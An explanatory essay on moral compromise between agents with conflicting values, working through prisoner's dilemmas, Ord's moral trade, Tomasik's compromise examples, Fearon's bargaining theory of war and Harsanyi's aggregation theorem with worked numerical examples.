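# Moral compromise and preference-mixing between agents with conflicting values

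## Why agents with different values end up working against each other

In a moral compromise, agents who disagree about what matters each act partly on the other's values, and each expects to do better by its own values than it would without the arrangement. The agents may be people, political movements, states or AI systems. Game theory gives a precise account of the underlying problem, in which agents who each pursue their own values without malice or error can bring about a result that they all rank below another they could have had.

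In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes two coworkers who disagree about guns. Rebecca defends the right to bear arms, while Christopher thinks there is no such right and worries about the harm guns do. Congress is debating a gun control bill, and each plans to give $1,000 to a charity, Rebecca's opposing the bill and Christopher's supporting it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will roughly cancel out, and that both of them think well of Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity. Each would still rather give their own $1,000 to the fight over the bill than to Oxfam. But each also prefers $2,000 for Oxfam to $1,000 for each side of the fight, so they agree to give to Oxfam instead.

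Without the onlooker, they would have spent $2,000 on a stalemate. It is worth going through slowly why two well-meaning people would do that.

### The gun campaigns as a game

The only figures Ord gives are dollar amounts, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose Rebecca values each $1,000 given to her own campaign at 1, to the opposing campaign at −1, and to Oxfam at 0.3. Christopher assigns the same values from his side, and each decides separately. The table gives Rebecca's total first and Christopher's second.

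| | Christopher gives to Oxfam | Christopher gives to gun control |
|---|---|---|
| **Rebecca gives to Oxfam** | 0.6, 0.6 | −0.7, 1.3 |
| **Rebecca gives to gun rights** | 1.3, −0.7 | 0, 0 |

Numbers like these make up a utility function, a numerical summary of what an agent prefers, including its moral aims. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to all of Rebecca's numbers, or doubling them, doesn't change the preferences they describe, so her 1.3 can't be compared with Christopher's 1.3 as if both were dollar amounts. The next few steps don't require such a comparison, because they compare each person's numbers only with that person's other numbers.

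If Christopher gives to his campaign, Rebecca gets 0 by giving to hers (1 − 1) and −0.7 by giving to Oxfam (0.3 − 1). If he gives to Oxfam, she gets 1.3 by giving to her campaign (1 + 0.3) and 0.6 by giving to Oxfam (0.3 + 0.3). Campaigning is therefore her dominant strategy, since it leaves her 0.7 better off whatever he does. The same is true for Christopher, so both campaign and both get 0. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player could gain by changing their own choice alone. If both gave to Oxfam, each would get 0.6, but that outcome is not an equilibrium because either could get 1.3 by switching to their campaign.

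This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025) defines the symmetric version by the order of four payoffs, from highest to lowest: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. In this case the payoffs are 1.3, 0.6, 0 and −0.7. An agent defects here when it acts only on its own values, although both agents would do better if both held back. The name comes from the mathematician Albert Tucker's story about two suspects whom a prosecutor questions separately. In the version in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), both serve ten years if both confess and two years if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner serves twelve. Confessing shortens each prisoner's sentence by two years whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves eight years more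 than if both had stayed silent.

The dilemma arises because Rebecca and Christopher have different aims, each can affect the other's, and neither has an individual reason to hold back. It doesn't require selfishness, though many people think it does, and prison sentences make the players look selfish. Rebecca gives away $1,000 in every cell of the table, and all her numbers measure how good the world is by her values.

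### What cooperation costs and what it gives

When Rebecca moves her $1,000 from gun rights to Oxfam, she gives up something worth 1 and gets something worth 0.3, a net loss of 0.7 by her own values. By Christopher's values, the same move removes a harm of 1 and adds a good of 0.3, a gain of 1.3. Likewise, when Christopher makes his move, he loses 0.7 and she gains 1.3. We can write *c* for the loss to the person who moves the money and *b* for the gain to the other person.

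Game theorists call this structure the donation game. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, a paper on the evolution of cooperation, gives its payoffs: *b* − *c* for each player if both cooperate, 0 for each if both defect, and, if only one cooperates, −*c* for the cooperator and *b* for the defector. Setting *c* to 0.7 and *b* to 1.3 gives the table above. Parfit's prisoners also fit, with *c* at two years and *b* at ten. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever *b* > *c* > 0. In the symmetric case, each player can check whether *b* is greater than *c* on a single scale, by asking whether they gain more from the other's restraint than they lose by their own.

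These conditions are easy for Rebecca and Christopher to meet. Suppose $1,000 to Oxfam is worth *q* to each of them instead of 0.3. Then *c* is 1 − *q* and *b* is 1 + *q*. Any positive *q* makes *b* larger than *c*, so a better joint result exists if they both value Oxfam at all. Any *q* below 1 keeps *c* positive, so each is still tempted to keep campaigning until they value Oxfam as highly as their own cause.

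A deal is harder to reach when each side overrates itself. Ord considers the case in which each donor thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then counts the opposing gift as −0.5, so the two campaign gifts together are worth 0.5 to each donor instead of 0. Two gifts to Oxfam are still worth 0.6, so a deal remains possible, but the gain falls from 0.6 to 0.1. There is no gain if each donor values a gift to Oxfam no more than a quarter as much as a gift to their own campaign.

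*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) lists several other reasons why real campaigns might not cancel as neatly as these two. The weaker side may not want to admit its weakness by accepting a rate other than one for one. Opposed organisations also do other work. Planned Parenthood, for example, lobbies for abortion rights but also provides many services. And some political giving may be a way of showing which side one is on. If giving to the cause carries an extra value *s* for the donor, whatever its effect, then two campaign gifts are worth *s* to each donor, and once *s* passes 0.6 they have no reason to deal. So the existence of rival charities does not by itself prove that their donors are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. Still, Ord puts annual giving to such opposed pairs at hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, and it would be odd if none of those donors were in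 Rebecca and Christopher's position.

### The fallback and the frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which neither side can gain unless the other loses. Three of the four cells lie on it, including both lopsided ones. At 1.3 and −0.7, for example, any change that helps Christopher hurts Rebecca. The only cell off the frontier is 0 and 0, where the pair end up if each plays their dominant strategy.

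The fallback, or disagreement point, is what each side expects if they reach no agreement. Here it is also 0 for each. In Ord's treatment of trade between moral views, someone who can walk away will refuse anything worse than the fallback. Neither Christopher nor Rebecca will accept −0.7 when they can have 0, which leaves both giving to Oxfam. They could also toss a coin to decide who campaigns while the other gives to Oxfam. That would be worth 0.3 to each in expectation (the average of 1.3 and −0.7), which is better than the fallback but half as good as both giving to Oxfam.

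The fallback in this example is a stalemate, but often it is a fight that one side will win. Tomasik imagines two ideologies racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI system with broad human-level abilities, and assumes that the winner can then impose its values everywhere. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so its fallback has an expected value of 50. Suppose the welfarists instead settle for removing 60% of the suffering animals. They keep some of every species and choose the animals the ecologists will miss least, such as insects that the larger animals do not depend on. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as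 victory. Each side would then get a certain 60 instead of an expected 50.

The extra 10 arises because the two sides care most about different things and each can satisfy its most important concerns first, which makes the first half of what it wants worth more than the second. An agent for whom the second half is worth more would rather fight. Tomasik's example is someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. With all the available matter *M*, such an agent gets *M*², so an even chance of everything is worth *M*²/2, while a guaranteed half share is worth only *M*²/4. Such agents face no dilemma over splitting the matter, because the split is not an improvement for them. Tomasik suspects that they are rare.

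### Moralities that defeat themselves

Rebecca and Christopher hold opposed views about guns, but Parfit showed that people who share a moral outlook can also work against each other. He calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, the aims it sets for each of them will be worse achieved than if no one had. Only agent-relative theories, which set different aims for different people, can be self-defeating in this way. Ordinary morality is one such theory, since most people believe that they owe more to their own children, friends, patients or fellow citizens than to strangers.

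His example concerns two parents who cannot communicate. Each can save either their own child from a lesser harm, counted here as 2, or the other's child from a greater harm, counted as 3. If each parent saves their own child, both children suffer the greater harm, and each parent's aim falls short by 3. If each saves the other's child, both children suffer only the lesser harm, and the shortfall is 2. Yet whatever the other parent does, putting one's own child first spares that child 2. This is the donation game again, with *c* = 2 and *b* = 3. Both children end up worse off because both parents correctly followed their morality.

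Parfit says such clear two-person cases are unusual because people can normally talk or will meet again, so one person's choice affects the other's. The pattern is very common in large groups. He gives the example of poor fishermen on an overfished sea. Each fisherman who takes a little more feeds his own children slightly better, but when all of them do, all their children are much worse fed. Governments that put their own citizens first can harm one another in the same way.

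A morality that gives everyone one common aim avoids the problem. If each person's aim is for outcomes to be as good as possible, then whenever their acts together produce the best outcome, each of them has done what the theory requires. But Parfit's proof assumes that everyone agrees on which outcomes are better. Two consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, can disagree about what makes results good. They then face the same problem as Rebecca and Christopher, even if both are impartial.

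Philosophers disagree about whether self-defeat counts against a moral theory. Parfit thinks it does, because a theory fails on its own terms if it undermines its followers' aims even when they all follow it successfully. He proposes revising such a theory. Where giving priority to one's own people is self-defeating, everyone should ideally do what best achieves the aims of each, and each person should do their part once enough others will. He admits that this revision has limits. If two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's, loving parents will probably save two children in total when they could have saved six. Parfit would still not wish the love away. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, rejects the idea that a sound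 morality can never be self-defeating in this way.

The case for compromise can be made without an answer. It requires only the weaker claim, which the arithmetic supports, that both sides end up with less of what they care about by working against each other. Rebecca can accept that claim without changing her beliefs about guns.

### Exchange, preference-mixing and persuasion

People use "giving weight to another's values" to mean quite different things, and much confusion comes from not distinguishing them. Suppose Rebecca gives to Oxfam. She may be doing it as an exchange, because Christopher gives to Oxfam in return. In that case her utility function has not changed, and if he backs out she will go back to funding gun rights. The table still describes her incentives when she pays, which is why Ord treats keeping such a deal as a prisoner's dilemma in its own right, at least where neither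 party can check on the other.

Preference-mixing changes the objective Rebecca pursues. She now acts on a weighted combination of the two utility functions, with weight *w* on Christopher's and 1 − *w* on her own. Giving to Oxfam lowers her own utility by 0.7 and raises his by 1.3, so she prefers it when 1.3*w* > 0.7(1 − *w*), or *w* > 0.35. Above that threshold she gives to Oxfam whatever he does. If Christopher mixes in the same way, both reach 0.6 without having to enforce a bargain. If only Rebecca mixes, she ends up at −0.7 by her original values, which may be generous but is not a compromise. The weight also means little until someone has decided how to compare the two utility scales. If Christopher's utilities are written in units half as large, his 1.3 becomes 2.6 and the threshold drops to about 0.21, although nothing about either person has changed.

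Persuasion differs from compromise. If Christopher convinces Rebecca that he is right about guns, both will give to gun control. That outcome is worth 2 by his values and by her new ones, but −2 by the values she held before the conversation. She may well have been right to change her mind, but persuasion has no condition that protects her earlier aims, and afterwards the two have no disagreement left to compromise over. Only exchange and preference-mixing count as compromise here, because only they can leave both sides better off by the values they started with.

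*Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* similarly distinguishes classic compromise from agreement on common ground. In a classic compromise, all sides sacrifice something, partly because of their opponents' will, to improve on the status quo as each sees it. Agreement on common ground sets the root disagreement aside and rests on values the parties share. Rebecca and Christopher's deal has elements of both. Without their shared regard for Oxfam, they would have nowhere to send the money, but each also gives up a campaign they still believe in, only because the other is on the opposite side. Neither has to respect the other's view of guns. Tomasik insists that compromise can be worth making with people whose goals one does not care about at all, or even fears.

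Agents might reach a compromise in four ways. They can exchange concessions while each keeps its own values, which Ord calls moral trade. They can adopt a joint objective, as in Tomasik's suggestion that rival factions agree on one "compromise payload" before anyone starts colonising space. They can come to have moral preferences that make cooperating worthwhile even when they would gain by defecting, and Parfit's list of solutions to the dilemma includes becoming trustworthy, Kantian or more altruistic. Or, if they reason alike, each can cooperate, expecting the other to make the same decision. *Sanity and Survival* (Hofstadter, 1985) applies this idea to such dilemmas and calls it superrationality.

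The objection to all four is that principles are not something to bargain with. Räikkä cites several philosophers who doubt that compromise can settle conflicts of principle. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) distinguishes compromises that people ought to make despite the wrong involved from "rotten" ones that, according to some, nobody should ever make.

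## Compromise as exchange between agents who keep their own values

Exchange is the least demanding way to compromise, because neither side has to change what it cares about. Each side only has to expect a better result than it would get by fighting, even if it has no sympathy for the other side and no doubt about its own view. Tomasik and Ord both argue for compromise on these terms.

Tomasik, using himself as an example, says his main concern is to reduce suffering and that he has serious reservations about humans colonising space. But he is willing to let other people pursue it because they care about it so much, and he hopes that in return they will keep safeguards against future suffering. He can make that offer without sharing their goal. If anything, someone who cares intensely about an outcome has more reason than a lukewarm supporter to want the best expected result available.

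### The frontier between ecologists and welfarists

At even odds, Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists each expect 50 from fighting, on a scale from 0 for defeat to 100 for victory, and about 60 from the deal he suggests. In an appendix he also gives a formula for the whole Pareto frontier, where *A* is the welfarists' utility and *E* is the most that the ecologists can then have:

*E* = 100 − *A*²/100

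He chose the formula for illustration, so the resulting numbers make the logic easy to check but aren't evidence about any real dispute.

| Welfarists (*A*) | Ecologists (*E*) | Cost to the ecologists of the welfarists' latest 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 20 | 96 | 4 |
| 40 | 84 | 12 |
| 60 | 64 | 20 |
| 80 | 36 | 28 |
| 100 | 0 | 36 |

The agreement that takes both sides equally far from defeat towards victory is the one where *E* equals *A*. This gives *A*² + 100*A* − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is 61.8. Each side can therefore have about 62 for certain instead of an expected 50. The deal at 60 each is slightly wasteful, since the ecologists could have 64 while the welfarists still have 60.

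Many other agreements also leave both sides better off than fighting. They range from one that gives the welfarists 50 and the ecologists 75 to one that gives the welfarists about 71 and the ecologists 50. One way to choose among them is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains.

The frontier bows outward because each side first gives up what it values least. When the welfarists gain their first 20 points, the ecologists lose only 4, because the insects go first. When the welfarists gain their last 20, the ecologists lose 36, because by then only the big, majestic animals are left. Similarly, starting from a complete welfarist victory, the welfarists lose about 11 points when the ecologists gain their first 20, and about 45 when the ecologists gain their last 20. An agreement can therefore have both sides give up what they value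 least and keep what they value most.

In a fight, by contrast, if the welfarists win with probability *p*, they expect 100*p* and the ecologists expect 100(1 − *p*), which always add up to 100. On the frontier, the welfarists can have the same 100*p* while the ecologists get 100(1 − *p*²). At even odds, that gives the ecologists 75 instead of 50. A side that is nearly sure to win has much less to gain. If the welfarists have only a 5% chance, an agreement can raise the ecologists from 95 to at most 99.75, but it could instead raise the welfarists from 5 to as much as 22.

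How far the frontier bows outward depends on which substitutes the ecologists will accept. Some might accept robot animals whose suffering switches off when a predator eats them, or virtual wildlife without suffering. Tomasik admits that the robots would probably still suffer somewhat and that not everyone would be satisfied. He notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is glad that there are real predators in his woods and would be less happy with "robot beasties".

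Refusing Tomasik's original deal would increase expected animal suffering, though a welfarist might see any such deal as a betrayal of the animals it leaves suffering. Under the deal, 40% of the animals go on suffering. If the welfarist refuses, there is an even chance that all of them do, or 50% in expectation.

### Why rivals should prefer a settlement to a fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, applied similar reasoning to states. He asked why wars keep happening when both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting, whoever wins. If they could agree in advance on the result the war would have produced, both would avoid those losses. So an explanation of a war has to show what stopped the governments from finding a settlement that both preferred, and not only that each expected to gain more than it lost.

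This argument works even without a bowed frontier. Suppose the frontier is a straight line, so that every point the ecologists gain is a point the welfarists lose. If each side would lose 10 points by fighting, each expects 40 from the fight, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40. Tomasik gives the example of two bull seals competing for a harem of 100 cows. If they are evenly matched, both do better by taking 50 cows each and avoiding injury, even if neither cares about the other.

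Tomasik reads Fearon as showing that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiating to fighting. Fearon himself argues only that a settlement better than fighting will exist under very broad conditions, and he describes two ways rational leaders can still fail to reach it.

One is that leaders have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. With no costs of fighting, the ecologists and welfarists can both be overconfident and still find an agreement, as long as neither puts its own chance of winning above about 62%. If each puts its chance at 60%, each will insist on at least 60, and some points on the frontier give both sides that much, but none gives both sides 70. They can't simply correct their estimates by talking, because a side that exaggerates its strength may get better terms.

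The other obstacle is commitment. A settlement that is better for both sides than war can still fail because one of them would have a reason to break it later. Full information doesn't remove that problem, so Tomasik's summary is too strong. The case for exchange has to rest on the narrower claim that a better deal usually exists, whether or not the parties can find it and make it last.

### What counts as moral trade

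Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". This is a narrower class than bargaining between states, which covers territory and money as well as principles.

His leading example involves two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering that the meat industry causes. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty in poor countries. He likes many vegetarian dishes but usually eats meat because it is a bit more convenient, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. Each is frustrated that the other won't make what looks like a small sacrifice. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and once a year they ask each other how it is going.

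Paul still thinks that animals don't matter, but giving up meat lets him send several hundred dollars a year to people in poverty with little sacrifice. Victoria cares about poverty and used to give about $100 a year, but she wouldn't have given 1% for that cause alone. By her values, she has roughly doubled her impact on animal suffering for a modest amount of money. Each bears a small cost of cooperation, *c*, and gives the other a large benefit, *b*.

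Unlike Rebecca and Christopher, Paul and Victoria are not in conflict, since Paul is neutral about Victoria's cause and she supports his. They can trade because they rank the causes differently and each can serve the other's preferred cause with little sacrifice. Moral trade therefore doesn't require open conflict, though conflict tends to make the waste easier to see.

Ord calls a moral trade pure when both parties think the result is morally better, and mixed otherwise. By this definition, the deal between Victoria and Paul is pure, even though each makes a small personal sacrifice. If Victoria instead paid a stranger to stop eating meat, and the stranger did it for the money, the trade would be mixed, because she would gain morally while the stranger would gain in comfort. Much of the charity sector already runs on mixed trade, since donors pay staff to do good that the staff would not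 otherwise have done.

The definition excludes some exchanges between people who happen to disagree about morality. If the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign, both may think the swap makes the world better, but they could trade because one had a spare car and the other had a web designer. They could have made the same swap if they had agreed about everything. Two people can also hold the same moral theory and still trade. If Mary and Susan both believe that people owe special care to their own families, they have duties to different families. That difference is enough for them to trade, as it would be for Parfit's two parents.

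Economists already count moral preferences among a person's preferences, so for them moral trade is just a kind of trade. Ord is struck by how little of it there is and how few mechanisms exist to help people do it. Part of the reason is that it requires trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway.

A moral trade that the parties approve of can still make things worse by the standards of people outside it, just as an ordinary sale can harm the neighbours. Ord thinks such harms are unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part, partly because many trades will also please outsiders. That is a plausible guess, but it depends on wide participation, and the animals in Tomasik's example cannot take part.

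### When no single option beats the fallback

Fearon considers whether some issues are indivisible, meaning that they allow no compromise. He mentions abortion and the question of which prince should sit on the throne of Spain, but finds neither example wholly convincing. Most disputes have several dimensions, so one side can concede on another dimension. Rivals could also take turns or draw lots. When they don't, he thinks the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the issue itself.

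Ord works out two of these devices for moral trade. He imagines two people, here called Nadia and Joel, who are about to spend a Sunday afternoon working on separate projects that reflect their different moral views. They would achieve more by working together on one project. But each thinks the other's project is so much less valuable that helping with it would be slightly worse than carrying on alone. They could alternate if this happened every week, but they have only one afternoon.

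Suppose working separately is worth 5 to Nadia and 5 to Joel, each by their own values. Teaming up on Nadia's project is worth 10 to her and 4 to Joel, and teaming up on Joel's is worth 4 to her and 10 to him. Neither joint option is acceptable to both, because each leaves one of them with 4 instead of 5.

They could hold a lottery. If they toss a coin and both work on the winner's project, each expects 7, the average of 10 and 4. The odds can also be uneven, since both expect more than 5 as long as the chance of picking Nadia's project is between one in six and five in six. This is an improvement for both, but the loser must still turn up and spend the afternoon on something worth only 4 to them.

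They could also use a side payment. One could pay the other directly, but Ord keeps the trade purely moral by having one of them redirect some charitable giving. Suppose that moving $100 of Nadia's donations to a charity Joel prefers makes things worse by 1 in her view and better by 2 in his. If they team up on her project and she redirects $200, each ends up with 8, which is better for both than the coin toss.

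Ord says that in his set-up the best side payment will beat the lottery unless the value of the payments changes a great deal as they grow. As the lottery's odds shift towards Joel's project, Nadia loses 1 for every 1 he gains. When she moves donations to his favoured charity, she loses only 1 for every 2 he gains. Now suppose that moving $100 from her charity to his means she loses 2 and he gains only 1. She shouldn't pay him at that rate, but if Joel moves $100 in the opposite direction, he loses 1 and she gains 2. They should then team up on his project and let him make the payment, and again both can reach 8. Side payments tie with the lottery if the rate is exactly one for one.

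Lotteries still have an advantage when the parties lack the divisible good, valued at different rates by each side, that side payments require, because almost any two people can toss a coin.

### Diminishing returns, risk and different wants

How much two sides can gain depends partly on how the value of resources changes as a side gets more of them. Suppose both sides want the same resources and each side's utility depends only on its share *x*. The table compares a guaranteed half share with an even chance of getting everything. The final column gives the smallest guaranteed share that is as good as the gamble.

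| Utility of a share *x* | Certain half | Even chance of everything | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* (diminishing returns) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| *x* (constant returns) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*² (increasing returns) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Two agents with equal chances of winning a fight for all the resources can both do better by splitting them whenever their smallest acceptable shares add up to less than 1. If both have diminishing returns, with utility √*x*, each needs only a quarter, which leaves half to divide as a gain. Diminishing returns and risk aversion are the same thing in this set-up, since such an agent prefers a guaranteed half to an even chance of getting everything.

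Compromise can leave a gain to share even if only one agent has diminishing returns. If the other has constant returns, their minimum shares add up to 0.75, which leaves a quarter of the resources as the gain. Tomasik compares this to insurance, which benefits both sides because the customer dislikes risk and the company hardly minds it for sums of that size. His extreme case is an egoist who just wants one immortal copy of herself. She might have almost no chance of winning control of the future outright, but a copy would need very few resources, so a general settlement could give her nearly everything she wants.

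Tomasik's agent who values a happy brain by the square of its size is in the bottom row. Two such agents would each demand 71% of the matter, so no division would satisfy both. But one of them could still make a deal with an agent whose utility is √*x*, because that agent would accept 25% and the two demands add up to 96%. With 73% for the first and 27% for the second, both do slightly better than they would by fighting. Even two agents with increasing returns could agree to toss a coin for everything, which gives each of them the same odds as an evenly matched war without the damage. So Tomasik's exception applies to splitting the resources, and Ord's lottery avoids it whenever fighting would do damage and the loser can be relied on to accept the result.

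With constant returns, two sides can both gain from splitting resources instead of racing for them only if they value those resources differently. Tomasik imagines a race between a faction that wants to run simulations of happy lives and a faction that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The first mainly needs stars, for energy, and the second mainly needs planets, for iron and carbon. Suppose the first values all the stars at 9 and all the planets at 1, and the second does the reverse. If the winner takes everything and the odds are even, each expects 5 from the race. If the first takes the stars and the second takes the planets, each gets 9 for certain. If both valued the stars at 9 and the planets at 1, their utilities would add up to 10 under any division, so they couldn't both get more than the 5 they already expect.

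*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, lists differences that could keep trade worthwhile even in a technologically advanced society. Groups might want different natural resources or resources in different places. Some might want goods soon while others are happy to wait, and some might accept risks that others would give up resources to avoid. Trade based on differing predictions might become less common, because people with very good advice would disagree less often about what will happen.

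MacAskill and Moorhouse's most dramatic example divides the universe by location. Most people in a future society might be satisfied with a fairly familiar kind of utopia, while a minority of total utilitarians wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach, both groups get something close to the best future they can imagine. This could work even if the minority were much smaller than the majority. They compare the minority to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. Though he owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, he can buy most of the coins because few of their owners care about them as much as he does. Moorhouse returned to the idea in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where he described people who can expect a great future through trade because other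 people place little value on what they want.

### Hybrid goods

So far each side has had its own share of the resources, but sometimes the same resources can serve both. MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views resource-compatible when one use of the resources almost fully satisfies both, even though the best use according to one view would be nearly worthless according to the other. In their example, a hedonist cares only about bliss and someone else cares mainly about wisdom. Left alone, the hedonist might create blissful beings with no wisdom. But the two could agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such an outcome a hybrid good.

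Tomasik gives a simpler example, in which a paperclip maximiser has twice the power of a staple maximiser and so has a two in three chance of winning a fight. Each is risk-neutral and cares only about its own product. A guaranteed split of the resources, two thirds to one third, gives each the same expected amount as fighting, so, as Tomasik points out, neither strictly gains by agreeing to it. But suppose someone designs a staple that can hold paperclips inside it. The staple maximiser wouldn't normally fill its staples, but it could do so in return for more resources.

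Suppose a unit of resources makes either one paperclip or one staple with half a paperclip inside. If half the resources go to filled staples and half to plain paperclips, the total is 0.75 of the maximum paperclips and 0.5 of the maximum staples. The expected results of the fight were 0.67 for paperclips and 0.33 for staples. Both sides gain, although their utilities are still linear and their preferences haven't changed.

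Hybrid goods that are easy to imagine may be hard to find in practice. The blissful and wise society works well as a compromise only if wisdom doesn't reduce bliss much. If the most efficient way to produce bliss is a mind with hardly any thoughts, then every bit of wisdom leaves the hedonist with less bliss, and the hybrid could be no better than dividing the resources.

### Why similar views may gain least

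This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse are doubtful about trade between agents who value resources linearly and don't discount the future. If each agent has a highly particular idea of the best thing to make, a hybrid is unlikely to give either much more than it could get by keeping its own resources. Trade would be easier if they wanted resources in different places or at different times, but such agents may not care about either.

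They add that sharing an interest can make compromise harder, and describe this as a "narcissism of small differences". Annie and Bob both think that spiritual worship matters most, but they worship different gods. Claudia mainly cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, even though her values look closer to Bob's. Annie can give up some land she doesn't need for worship, and Claudia can give up some buildings she doesn't need for conservation. Annie and Bob, like the two factions that both want the stars, want the same things for incompatible purposes, in their case buildings. A hybrid service won't satisfy them either, because they agree that nobody can worship both gods at once.

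Similarity doesn't always have this effect. Rebecca and Christopher could make their deal only because they both valued Oxfam. Annie and Bob do badly because they agree on which resources matter but disagree on what to do with them, and there is no third use that both would welcome.

Linear views could also become more common. As people grow richer, they satisfy the wants that have diminishing returns and spend further money on whatever they can always use more of. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this could be collecting galaxies or outdoing a rival's galactic art as easily as helping others. People with modest wants might therefore get a better bargain before they are rich, because once those wants are met they have nothing left to trade for. This argument concerns a very distant and wealthy society, whereas most present-day disputes are between people whose wants are far from satisfied.

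Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* gives a more hopeful account of linear views. Each party can spend its resources on an idiosyncratic good, which only that party values, or on a consensus good, which everyone values no matter who funds it. Suppose ten parties each have one unit to spend. A unit spent on an idiosyncratic good is worth 1 to the party that spends it, while a unit spent on the consensus good is worth 0.3 to every party. If they all fund their own goods, each gets 1. If they all fund the consensus good, each gets 3, even though no one has diminishing returns or has adopted anyone else's values.

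An agreement to fund the consensus good is worthwhile only if enough parties join. Two parties would get only 0.6 each from it, less than the 1 each would get by keeping its money for its own use. Four would get 1.2 each, so they would gain by agreeing. But any one of the four would do better still if only the other three contributed, since it would get 0.9 from their spending and 1 from its own.

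## Compromise as a joint objective that all parties pursue

If the parties make a separate deal to fund the consensus good, each keeps its own aims and resources, so each is tempted to withhold its contribution whenever a payment is due. They could instead pool their units in one fund, which would leave no party with a contribution to withhold, and give the fund's manager a single utility function to maximise.

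A joint objective can also prevent waste that separate deals allow even when everyone keeps their word. Suppose the deep ecologists and animal welfarists jointly manage two regions and negotiate over each one separately. In the north they adopt a rule that raises the ecologists' utility by 1 and lowers the welfarists' by 3. In the south they adopt one that raises the welfarists' utility by 1 and lowers the ecologists' by 3. Each side gets one rule it wants but ends up 2 worse off than if they had adopted neither.

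They went wrong by trading one side's utility against the other's at different rates in the two regions. If they use one rate everywhere, they give each side a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum. With equal weights, each rule scores 1 − 3 = −2 and neither passes. Even lopsided weights avoid the waste. If the ecologists' utility counts four times as much, the northern rule scores 4 − 3 = 1 and passes, while the southern one scores 1 − 12 = −11 and fails. The welfarists may resent that result, but any change that helped them would make the ecologists worse off.

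### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave this idea an exact form in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain his theorem in terms of prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has three assumptions:

- Each individual's evaluation of prospects follows expected utility theory.
- The group's evaluation does too.
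- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. This condition is called Ex-Ante Pareto.

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. An agent can compare any two prospects, and its comparisons are transitive. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which of them is better (this is called independence). And a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed.

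Given these assumptions, the group's utility function must have the form

*U* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ + *b*

where each *a* is a positive weight and *b* is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each values a banana at 1 and a coconut at 0. Suppose Ann values an apple at 0.8, meaning she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut. Bob values a strawberry at 0.5. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Suppose giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut is worth 0.6 to the group, and the reverse is worth 0.4.

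If Bob is certain to get a coconut, only Ann's fruit can vary, so the group must follow her evaluation. An apple for her and a coconut for him is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. By the same reasoning, a coconut for her and a strawberry for him is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so the tosses are equally good for each of them and hence for the group. If an apple and a strawberry together are worth *x* to the group, then half of *x* equals half the sum of 0.48 and 0.2. So *x* is 0.68, which is Ann's utility times 0.6 plus Bob's times 0.4.

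The type of unanimity the group respects determines what the weights can be. In the version Pivato sets out in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, if the group only has to be indifferent whenever all its members are, it must use a weighted sum, but some weights could be negative. If the group also ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. The full condition makes them all positive. The weights are unique, apart from a common scaling factor, if each individual has some choice that matters to them alone.

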